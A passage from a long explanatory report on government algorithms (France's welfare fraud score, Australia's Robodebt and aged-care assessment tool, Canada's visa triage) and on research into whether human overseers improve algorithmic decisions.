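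The claimants also argue that calculating the score is already an automated decision under EU data-protection law, because inspectors check nearly every file in the top 1 percent. Cnaf maintains in *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) that the decision to check remains human. Under the old model, inspectors left 37 percent of the files scoring 0.9 or more unchecked for at least a year.

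By January 2026 the number of organisations had grown to 25, and France's official ombudsperson, the Défenseur des droits, had told the court that the algorithm was discriminatory. The court planned to close the written phase at the end of that month, and the claimants expected a hearing in the spring, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026).

### Why vague aims resist coding

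Politicians often agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose. In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, gives the example of emergency loans to businesses during the pandemic. Some supporters may want to save jobs, while others want to lend to firms that will repay. They can agree on who may apply without resolving this difference. An algorithm that chooses between applicants needs an objective, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each aim.

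This problem mainly affects systems that rank or predict. A program could apply a fixed list of eligibility rules without anyone stating what the loans are for. But legislators sometimes leave the rules vague too. Nathalie Smuha's *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law* (2024) describes a Belgian law that lets migrants apply for a residence permit from within the country in "exceptional circumstances". Someone designing a program to apply this law would have to decide in advance what that phrase means, as with the café's "reasonable room".

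England's 2020 exam grades are an example of conflicting aims. The pandemic had prevented exams, so teachers predicted each pupil's grades and ranked the pupils in every class. To prevent grade inflation, an algorithm gave most weight to each school's grades from earlier years. This lowered the results of excellent pupils at schools with poor records. The algorithm did not adjust grades in classes too small for reliable statistics, which helped private schools. Coyle argues that keeping each school's grades stable was incompatible with being fair to individuals. After a few days of uproar, the government awarded everyone the grades their teachers had predicted.

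### When a hidden choice becomes public

Supporters of explicit thresholds reply that caseworkers have always made these trade-offs without recording them. An inspector who has time for only 50 files must leave the rest unopened, and may choose which to open by instinct. A written formula lets outsiders examine the choice. Coyle notes that some scholars welcome this, because a legislature could then set a clear aim and add conditions, such as releasing equal proportions of different groups on bail.

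Written weights also make absurd results easier to prove. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for disabled adults, and a lawsuit revealed that it subtracted $8,095 from some people's budgets if they had "other neurological impairment(s)". It would have been harder to prove that an official undervalued such conditions, because there would have been no written deduction to cite.

Another French dispute supports this reply. In November 2026 La Quadrature du Net (2026) began a separate case against arrangements that let police ask benefit offices to check particular people. It says that these arrangements lead to several thousand checks a year, including checks on protesters arrested at a demonstration, and that an officer's suspicion is enough to prompt one. Nobody can inspect how an officer forms that suspicion in the way they could inspect the multipliers in a score.

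This reply is compatible with Hatipoğlu's complaint that citizens receive only a technical result. A formula is explicit to anyone who can read it, but a claimant who receives only a letter learns nothing about the threshold. Cnaf refused to publish the code of the model in use until January 2026, when it released the code of its new model. Publication can also do harm. Cnaf's ethics group warned that figures on single parents' mistakes might revive old accusations that they lied about living alone.

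Public debate has followed most quickly where many people could see the effect at once. English pupils received their grades at the same time and could compare them with what their teachers had expected. Housing benefit claimants each saw only their own investigation, and the pattern became public after three years because a campaign group asked for the data. In France, organisations with lawyers and statisticians forced a public debate. Members of the Assemblée nationale proposed an amendment that would make checks random unless facts suggested fraud.

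The French debate has mostly been about whether to score people at all, and much less about where to set the threshold. Random checks would spread the burden evenly, but on Cnaf's figures, about 82 of every 100 would find no large, long-lasting overpayment.

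## Australia's welfare debts and aged-care assessments

In France, a high fraud score leads only to an inspection. In a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019, based on a calculation that was often wrong. Australians are now arguing about an algorithm that sets how much home care the government will fund for an older person. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's advisory panel on aged care, has compared it to Robodebt.

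### How averaging produced false debts

Unemployment benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only the total an employer had paid them over a whole year. The Robodebt scheme compared this total with the earnings the person had reported. If the two did not seem to match and the person did not supply payslips, the scheme divided the total evenly across the fortnights and recalculated the benefit using that average.

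Suppose, with simplified rules, that the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman is out of work for 13 fortnights and claims the full benefit. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Over the year she earns $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
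| Benefit due each fortnight | $600 | $150 |
| Benefit paid each fortnight | $600 | $600 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging would have done no harm if she had earned the same amount every fortnight. It would also have given the right total if her earnings had varied but she had drawn a partial benefit all year, because overestimates in some fortnights would have cancelled underestimates in others. Averaging produces errors for people who move in and out of work, the group unemployment benefits are largely meant for.

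Officials had long used tax records to find possible overpayments, which staff then investigated, for example by asking employers for payroll records. Robodebt instead left it to recipients to prove what they had earned, sometimes several years earlier. Staff still processed cases by hand in 2015, but from 2016 an online system sent letters and calculated debts, usually without anyone checking them. The number of reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

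Removing staff greatly increased the number of false debts, but officials who averaged incomes by hand in 2015 had also produced them. Human involvement helped only when staff had the time and instructions to find out what people had really earned.

### Who answered for Robodebt

The government defended averaging until November 2019, when it conceded in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato that averaging alone could not establish that she owed anything. It had taken her tax refund to pay the supposed debt. In June 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the same court approved a class action settlement. He found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about $751 million of it. The government refunded the money and paid a further $112 million in compensation.

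A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in late 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet the next year did not mention that the law would need to change. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled by failing to ask an obvious question about the omission. Morrison rejected the finding. Holmes also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, did nothing of substance when she learned of evidence that averaging was illegal.

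In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Those who had already left the service faced no penalty under the code. In February 2025 the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which had at first declined to act, decided to investigate six people whom Holmes had referred to it.

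The government agreed in September 2025 to pay another $475 million to settle a second class action, which relied on what the royal commission had revealed about officials' knowledge. Parliament passed a law to facilitate the payments a year later, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). Cabinet had expected Robodebt to save more than $1 billion, but UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, estimates that the scheme affected half a million people and that addressing the injustice cost taxpayers about $2 billion.

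Robodebt gives little support to the idea that responsibility disappears when an algorithm decides. Anyone could understand the calculation, and the commission could establish who had received which advice. Ministers made the political choice to have claimants disprove a debt so that the government could save money. But five years passed between the legal advice and the government's concession in court, and few of the people responsible suffered any consequence beyond damage to their reputations.

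### From an assessor's answers to a funding level

Support at Home, the programme that pays for older Australians' care in their own homes, began on 1 November 2025. It has eight levels of ongoing funding, from about $11,000 to about $78,000 a year. A trained assessor, who usually visits the person, enters answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool and may also use some of its 11 clinical tests, which cover areas such as memory and mobility. An algorithm then assigns a funding level, refers the person to a programme for people with simpler needs, or classes them as ineligible for ongoing help at home. A separate algorithm assigns a priority, which affects how long they wait.

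In papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law, officials described how the funding algorithm works. It first assesses what the person can do, then how well their needs are already met, and finally "compounding factors" that complicate their situation. For example, if two men cannot shower alone, but one has a wife who helps him and the other lives by himself, the second step could distinguish between them. The third step could distinguish between two men who both live alone if one of them also has dementia.

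The third step uses regression equations fitted to past assessments. In October 2025 an official noted in an email that the legal rules set out the first two steps but not these equations. The official added that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. That was true of its design, but outsiders did not have the equations and so could not examine them. An older person who read the rules could not have worked out their own level.

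The department's main evidence for the algorithm was a trial in 2023, in which assessors completed 22,002 assessments. The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. Taylor Fry found that fewer than 3 percent of participants had taken the tests for incontinence or depression, probably because the others did not meet the criteria for them. Assessors also rarely used the memory tests during the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to.

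The consultancy Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data could support a system that would operate alongside human funding decisions. It wrote that it would be prudent to run such systems for a while before they affect funding. It did not review the algorithm itself, and its brief did not cover whether the algorithm would be good enough to replace the human decision-maker. Officials later cited the 22,000 assessments when explaining why assessors could no longer change the result, but Taylor Fry had not endorsed that use.

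Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* adds that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that these errors compound. If each test were right 95 percent of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right only 57 percent of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because few people take every test and a small error in one may not change the level. More seriously, the article says that no study has examined how well the tool's results predict the services people later use or how they fare.

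### A delegate with nothing to decide

An assessment delegate, who is a different person from the assessor, formally decides the funding level under section 78 of the Aged Care Act, but the rules bind the delegate to the algorithm's result. Officials wrote that rule 81-10 "does not allow for an ongoing classification different to the IAT Outcome", meaning the assessment tool's result. If the algorithm produces level 5, the assessor must recommend level 5 and the delegate must approve it.

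Under the rule, an assessor may still recommend a short-term programme, such as end-of-life care, or a place in a residential home. The software also kept its override button, which prompts the assessor for a reason. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing told assessors not to use the button to change an ongoing level, for example from 3 to 4, and planned to monitor its use through its contracts with the assessment organisations. Those contracts are worth $1.5 billion over five years, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*, so the organisations have a strong reason to comply.

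Assessors had expected more freedom. HelloCare (2025), a news site about aged care, reported that a government guide from May 2025 let them accept or adjust the tool's results. But officials told a Senate inquiry that the government had decided to remove this override before the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. That budget came out in May 2024, a year before the guide. HelloCare (2026) reported that Lynda Henderson, a consultant on the working group that helped design the tool, called the result a fundamental betrayal of what the group had intended.

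Parliament may not have noticed the change either. Paul Scarr, an opposition senator on the committee that examines new rules, found the ban on overrides in a user guide. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr (2026) pointed out that rule 81-10 does not mention overrides and that nobody had told the committee about a ban. The department's legal reading is still probably correct. If a rule lists the criteria for each level, a delegate who finds that a woman meets the criteria for level 3 has no power to give her level 4, even if the rule never mentions overrides. But senators reading those criteria could easily miss that they took a decision away from assessors and delegates.

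At the inquiry, the independent senator David Pocock asked what assessors were for if they could not change the result. Their work still matters because the algorithm depends on what they notice and record. An assessor who believes the man's claim that he showers without trouble, and doesn't ask about the bruise on his arm, will give the algorithm the wrong answer. The delegate can check the answers against the assessor's notes, but neither the delegate nor the assessor can act on important information that the form has no place for.

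### What the review requests show

A person who disagrees with their level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. People made 989 such requests in the five months after 1 November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25, according to David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*. Batt, an opposition member of parliament, attributes both figures to officials who gave evidence to the Senate.

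An increase in assessments cannot explain the rise in requests. Assessors were completing about 130,000 assessments a quarter in early 2026, and roughly one in 220 led to a request. In 2024–25 they completed more than 200,000, and fewer than one in 1,100 led to a request. The rate rose at least fivefold, though publicity about the algorithm may have prompted some people to complain about results they would once have accepted.

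Liao reports that the department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests by early June 2026.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of those finalised |
|---|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not accounted for | 65 | 11% |

The department affirmed or changed the decision in 224 requests, and changed it in 59 percent of them. *Labor’s scandalous aged care failings called out*, a statement from the Nationals, an opposition party, gave earlier figures, in which only five of 678 requests had succeeded by 24 February, compared with 36 percent in a previous period. That comparison was premature because many of the 678 were probably still waiting for an answer.

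A review can succeed even if the algorithm was right, because the assessor may have entered wrong answers. The rules presumably bind the reviewer too, in which case most successful reviews corrected such answers. Someone whose answers were recorded accurately, but whose situation the rules handle badly, would lose the review.

Sam Rae, the aged care minister, drew a much more favourable conclusion from the same figures. He said that about half of one percent of people had sought a review, and that this suggested the system was working accurately "well above 99 per cent of the time", according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio Perth* (2026). The inference is weak because a frail person who does not know how the algorithm reached its result can't easily tell that it is wrong, and may not have the energy to dispute it. Someone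 who receives too much funding has no reason to complain.

The critics' evidence cannot show the error rate either. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, collected more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers noticed these cases because something seemed wrong, and they earn more when their clients have larger budgets.

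### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. It found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate. The public could not find an adequate explanation of how answers led to results, and the Ombudsman wrote that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box".

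The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. This is a useful test because reproducing a result would let a lawyer or a doctor check one person's level without relying on the department.

In its defence, the department cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that these involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The 2024–25 assessments could still be valuable, because assessors were apparently free to adjust results at the time. The department may therefore have records of how often they disagreed with the tool, and whether they wanted to give people more support or less.

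The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. The report is therefore evidence about authority and explanation, but it doesn't show how well the algorithm performs. A department can act unreasonably by giving nobody the power to correct mistakes, even if it makes few. But without an error rate, nobody knows whether an override would correct hundreds of decisions a year or tens of thousands.

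The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Other clinicians can assess whether level 3 is clinically inappropriate for a woman who falls every week, but more care is in almost any older person's interests, so the "best interests" ground would have no obvious limit.

### The case for the same rules everywhere

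Rae's main argument is fairness. Assessors use their clinical skill to describe what a person needs, and the rules then convert that description into funding in the same way for everyone. He said that an assessor facing someone in need will naturally want to get them "the very best thing available". If some assessors give in to this more than others, people with the same needs will get different funding. A fixed rule removes differences that arise after assessors enter their answers, but not differences in the answers themselves. An assessor who wants a client to get more can still make the client's condition sound worse, and a ban on overrides may encourage this.

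The minister also said that the old system had left $4 billion unspent that could have gone to other people, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026). He denied that the government had introduced the algorithm to save money. HelloCare's *Robo aged care?* (2026) reported that in March he had attributed the unspent money to earlier over-allocation. Some people probably did receive larger budgets than they needed. Others may have been unable to find a carer, or may have been saving for when they would need more help, so the full $4 billion is not a reliable measure of over-allocation.

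Rae's evidence on speed is less convincing. He compared waits of up to 10 months for an assessment under the old system with a median of less than a month under the new one. Comparing a worst case with a typical wait does not show how much waits have fallen. The figures also do not show that banning overrides helped, because the government reorganised the whole assessment system at about the same time.

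### What an override would cost

In July 2026 Rae claimed that letting assessors override the tool would cost $6 billion to $11 billion and make people wait about five months longer for care. Egan (2026) called these claims unsubstantiated in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*.

About 380,000 people were due to be receiving Support at Home by the end of June, and moving someone from level 3 to level 4 costs about $8,000 a year. Raising every recipient by a step of that size would cost roughly $3 billion a year. If Rae's figures cover four years, as Australian budget estimates usually do, they imply that overrides would raise between half and nine-tenths of recipients by one level. That is hard to reconcile with his view that the tool fails only a small number of people, unless he expected assessors to be generous to nearly everyone.

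Even a modest number of overrides would affect other people if the budget stayed the same. Suppose $300 million pays for 10,000 people at an average of $30,000 each, and delegates then raise the funding of 1,000 of them by $8,000 each. The average rises to $30,800, so the same money covers about 9,740 people. About 260 people who would have left the waiting list stay on it.

Overriding someone's priority has a similar effect without changing anyone's budget. Rae said in June that people with high priority waited one to two months for a place, while those with medium priority waited six to seven. Moving a man from medium to high priority could bring his care forward by about five months, but unless the government funds more places, the people he overtakes will wait slightly longer.

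So each upward override also affects people the delegate has never met. That is a good reason to track the total, but not to leave a known mistake in place. When the algorithm gives one person too much, someone in the queue also loses care, and nobody notices. If delegates could correct mistakes in both directions, they might not increase total spending, because lowering some people's funding could offset raising others'. But the opposition's bill, as Aged Care Insite describes it, would let assessors intervene only when the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority, which would almost certainly lead to higher spending or longer waits.

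The size of the budget is also a political choice. In 2025 a Senate vote forced the government to release more home-care packages, according to The Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). Parliament could also fund overrides, perhaps by setting aside 2 percent of the programme's budget. Delegates would then have to compare the cases they wanted to raise, and ministers would have to defend the size of the reserve. Other fields have better evidence on whether delegates would choose the right cases.

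### The override bill and the government's alternative

The government first made an exception for one illness, motor neurone disease, which can disable people within months. The tool had repeatedly rated these patients' need for care as less urgent than it was. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a temporary priority pathway for them and a three-month review of how the tool sets priorities. The Weekly SOURCE (2026) confirmed that human oversight was not part of the review. The pathway treats everyone with the disease alike and needs no override, but it does nothing for people whose health is failing just as fast for another reason.

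On 2 July the Senate passed the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill, jointly sponsored by the opposition, the Greens and Pocock. It would let assessors change the tool's results, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and allow a reassessment for anyone assessed since 1 November 2025. Labor, the governing party, voted against it and has enough votes to block it in the House of Representatives, as Brown noted in *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm*. In late October assessors still had no legal power to override the results.

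On the morning of the vote, Rae promised that delegates would instead be able to send cases with exceptional circumstances to the head of the department, who could use discretion. The government expects this route to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, and expects to publish the report in the first half of 2027. When the Ombudsman recommended a broader power for delegates, the department only noted the recommendation and pointed to its own plan.

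Sending cases to one office lets it compare them and see their total cost. But the head of the department also has to keep the programme within its budget, and will decide without having met the person. How "exceptional" is defined will matter more than whether the route exists. UTS notes that in areas such as immigration visas, where an override has replaced internal review, officials use it only in highly exceptional circumstances.

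Political accountability has worked fairly quickly compared with Robodebt. Within a year of the tool's launch, senators had questioned officials, the minister had defended the policy in public, and the government had changed it twice. People assessed at the wrong level have had much less help. Craig Gear, head of the Older Persons Advocacy Network, welcomed the new route but said the government still had to clarify how people could appeal.

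### Rules for automated decisions in general

The Robodebt royal commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, including plain-language explanations, public access to the rules and algorithms, and a way to seek review. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit such decisions. The government accepted both recommendations but had implemented neither more than three years later. The Ombudsman found that the aged-care tool did not comply with them.

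In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, the bill would require federal agencies to disclose where they automate decisions and to provide human oversight and an override for high-risk ones, and it would give people a right to a fast review. Chaney accepts that automation can handle routine decisions faster and more consistently than people. The bill has no government sponsor, and Labor's majority in the House can stop it.

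Its next test could be the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled Australians. The government plans to use automated tools to determine who is eligible and how much support they receive. The scheme has no fixed number of places, so an override that gave one person more support would not make someone else wait. Taxpayers would pay for the extra support, and a minister who wanted to forbid overrides would have to defend the saving without arguing that overrides make others wait.

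## What happens when a person has the last word

Australia's override bill would let assessors change the algorithm's results, on the assumption that they would change the right ones. Many governments make the same assumption. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022), a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, examined 41 documents on the subject, including laws, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

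Green found two flaws in these policies. The first is that people do not reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. Some follow a system's advice despite evidence that it is wrong, which is called automation bias, while others reject good advice. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were. A common remedy is to explain an algorithm's output to the person checking it, but in some studies explanations made people trust the output more even when it was wrong.

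The other flaw is that a human overseer makes a poor system look acceptable and takes the blame when it fails. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The technology companies blamed the people who had used the match, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because he chose the system and they supplied it.

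Courts have relied on oversight in the same way. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. This is a fair criticism of the ruling but not of oversight in general, because an official can let a score change some decisions and still reject it in others.

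### When overrides improve accuracy

If every case has a right answer, three numbers determine whether decisions are better when a person has the last word. Let *e* be the algorithm's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the person spoils. Overrides improve accuracy only when

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Suppose an algorithm decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the errors corrects 50. The review adds more errors than it removes if the reviewer also changes more than 50 of the 900 correct decisions, or about 5.6 percent. Changing 5 percent of them would bring total errors down from 100 to 95, while changing 10 percent would raise the total to 140.

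Dividing both sides by *e* × *f* shows how well the reviewer must tell wrong outputs from right ones.

| Algorithm's error rate | Highest tolerable *f* if the reviewer catches half of the errors | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to override a wrong output than a right one |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16.7% | 3 |
| 10% | 5.6% | 9 |
| 2% | 1.0% | 49 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 99 |

So a reviewer can be much better than chance at spotting mistakes and still make the results worse.

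The formula counts all mistakes equally, which is often wrong. If each error the reviewer corrects would have done three times the harm of each one they introduce, the limit on *f* in the 10 percent row rises from 5.6 to 16.7 percent. How much worse one kind of mistake is than another is a political judgement, as it was in setting the threshold for fraud scores.

### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

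*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could reject it, a situation the New York bail simulations could not study. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended detaining about 16 percent of them. Judges overrode 18 percent of its recommendations, including more than half of those to detain.

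A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one simply because more defendants are free to commit it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. As in the New York study, the near-random assignment of cases to judges let them estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

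On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent chose whom to override no better than chance.

The remaining 10 percent, about six judges, did better than the algorithm. They were no more experienced than their colleagues, but were far less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and finances, none of which the algorithm considered. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

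Conditions in this court were poor for any kind of oversight. Judges usually decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, and hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. But the six or so successful judges worked under the same conditions, so lack of time cannot be the whole explanation.

### Child-welfare staff who resisted wrong scores

From August 2016, staff on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, saw a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. For some families, a fault made the software read parts of their records as zero and display the wrong score. This created a test that researchers could not ethically have arranged. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones for 11,802 referrals.

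Staff often resisted scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. The investigations supported their choices. Social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, and to 15 percent of the rest.

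The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. The system labelled the riskiest referrals "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Staff investigated 66 percent of all referrals with this label. When the label was a mistake, they investigated less often, but still in 57 percent of cases.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could hear the original allegation, look up the family's full records and take time to read them. Staff had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The kind of mistake probably mattered too. Someone who reads about three earlier investigations has good reason to doubt a low score, but it is harder to notice that a formula has given accurate records slightly too much weight. Because the study judged staff mainly against the corrected score, it shows that people can guard against a malfunction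 but doesn't show that they can make better decisions than a working algorithm.

Overrides can also help some groups more than others. In one experiment, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and were no more likely to follow it if it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. In a second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. If officials behave like this, they will correct an algorithm's mistakes less often for the people those mistakes already hurt most. In Allegheny County, however, investigation rates for the highest-risk referrals rose for both Black and White children after the county introduced the score, and slightly more for White children.

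### Studies from 2026

Newer AI systems can explain themselves in ordinary language, but this has not reliably made people better at checking them. In a preregistered experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was right 75 percent of the time. They overrode correct advice in 20.8 percent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent, so they rejected about 28 percent of the correct advice and 39 percent of the wrong advice.

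The participants could distinguish right advice from wrong advice to some extent. But the advice was wrong 25 percent of the time, so to do as well as they would have by always agreeing, they had to be three times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. They were only 1.4 times as likely, and their accuracy was about 64 percent instead of 75 percent. More detailed displays changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they distinguished good advice from bad.

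Court reviewers did much better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit, and a reviewer must still check that the claim meets several legal requirements. Without help, reviewers did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement. With its help, they caught most of its mistakes and matched or outperformed it on most requirements. They accepted some wrong recommendations but gained more from the correct ones. The mistakes may have been easier to see because reviewers checked one definite requirement at a time instead of making a single overall judgement about a person.

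Agencies could also send people only the cases where a model is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions for which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Seeing the model's two most likely answers helped people when the model was right, but made no meaningful difference when it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people worked on smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. Sending difficult cases to a person therefore makes sense, but the person should probably not see the model's answers first.

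*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) makes a broader case for human discretion in child welfare. Caseworkers discuss ambiguous cases with colleagues and supervisors, and the study found that language models on their own do not reproduce this process. This is a good reason to doubt that one official approving a model's output can replace those discussions, though it does not show that the models reach worse conclusions.

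### Testing oversight before relying on it

Green wants governments to adopt "institutional oversight" rather than remove the human overseer and let algorithms decide alone. Under this system, an agency publishes a written case for an algorithm and may use it only after the public or an elected body has approved. The agency must consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the agency can rely mainly on the algorithm. People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable. In mixed cases, people should decide by default and use the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

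That research would begin in a laboratory with members of the public, then move to the officials who will use the system, and continue after its launch. For public approval, Green suggests adapting a rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before using surveillance technology. This would make the head of an agency answer for the choice of system, instead of the clerk answering for each output. Experiments could measure *c* and *f* for predictions, while the public vote matters most for the political choices behind them.

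Green's book *Algorithmic Realism*, published in October 2026, applies this thinking to all of data science. He said in an interview (Hendrix 2026, *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*) that an algorithm can score well for accuracy and fairness and still fail because its users misunderstand or do not want the information it gives them. According to *Pour un réalisme algorithmique* (Guillaud 2026), the book proposes moving from a "human in the loop" to an "algorithm in the loop", which means starting with the decision people have to make and asking whether an algorithm would improve it.

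Guillaud describes how Green went to Boston to help ambulances arrive faster and found that crews were spending much of their time on people who needed social services rather than emergency medicine. The city created a separate team for those calls, which freed ambulances for emergencies. A person checking whether a program sent ambulances to the right streets would not have learned from this that many patients needed a different service.

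### Canada's visa triage

Canada already requires something like Green's written case. Before a federal agency uses an automated decision system, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about risks and safeguards. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the assessment for a system that sorts visitor visa applications with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

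The system sorts applications by complexity and can find some applicants eligible without an officer. An officer still checks whether these applicants are admissible to Canada, and may reconsider their eligibility. Officers decide all the other cases and make every refusal. The immigration department does not tell officers which rules the system applied or show them its analysis.

This is a sensible defence against automation bias, because officers cannot defer to a score they never see. It also means that an applicant whom the system wrongly rates as difficult may wait longer but is not automatically refused a visa. However, officers who know that software approves the easy cases can guess that the files they receive were not rated easy. And because officers do not know the rules, they cannot notice if the rules unfairly send one group of applicants to a slower queue.

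The process has been unclear to applicants even when a person refused them. One man needed a visa for a four-hour stopover in Canada on his way to Japan, and stated that he had C$1,500 for it. The refusal letter said that his finances were insufficient and that the officer was not satisfied he would leave the country. His friend quoted the letter on Reddit and asked, "Is this not enough?", but the quoted passage did not state how much money he needed.

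Officers also use Chinook, a separate tool based on Microsoft Excel that summarizes applications. Lawyers have complained that officers sometimes rely on these summaries instead of the full file, and refuse people with standard wording. The department replies that Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions. Both sides may be right, because an officer can make a decision personally, as the law requires, without having read most of what the applicant sent.

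The department rated the triage system's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". On Reddit, applicants described waiting most of a year, and a pregnant woman worried that another refusal would make her parents miss the birth of her baby. These posts are not a representative sample, and only about 5 percent of those that Das and colleagues collected were specifically about visitor visas. Although they cannot establish that the triage system caused any delay or refusal, they show that people can have little idea what a decision depended on, even when the assessment is published and a human makes the decision.

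### What makes oversight real

A person can correct an algorithm only if they have enough time to examine the case. An official who must clear 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research that links time pressure and complex tasks to relying too much on a computer's advice. If an agency saves money by giving each reviewer more cases, it should expect *c* to fall.

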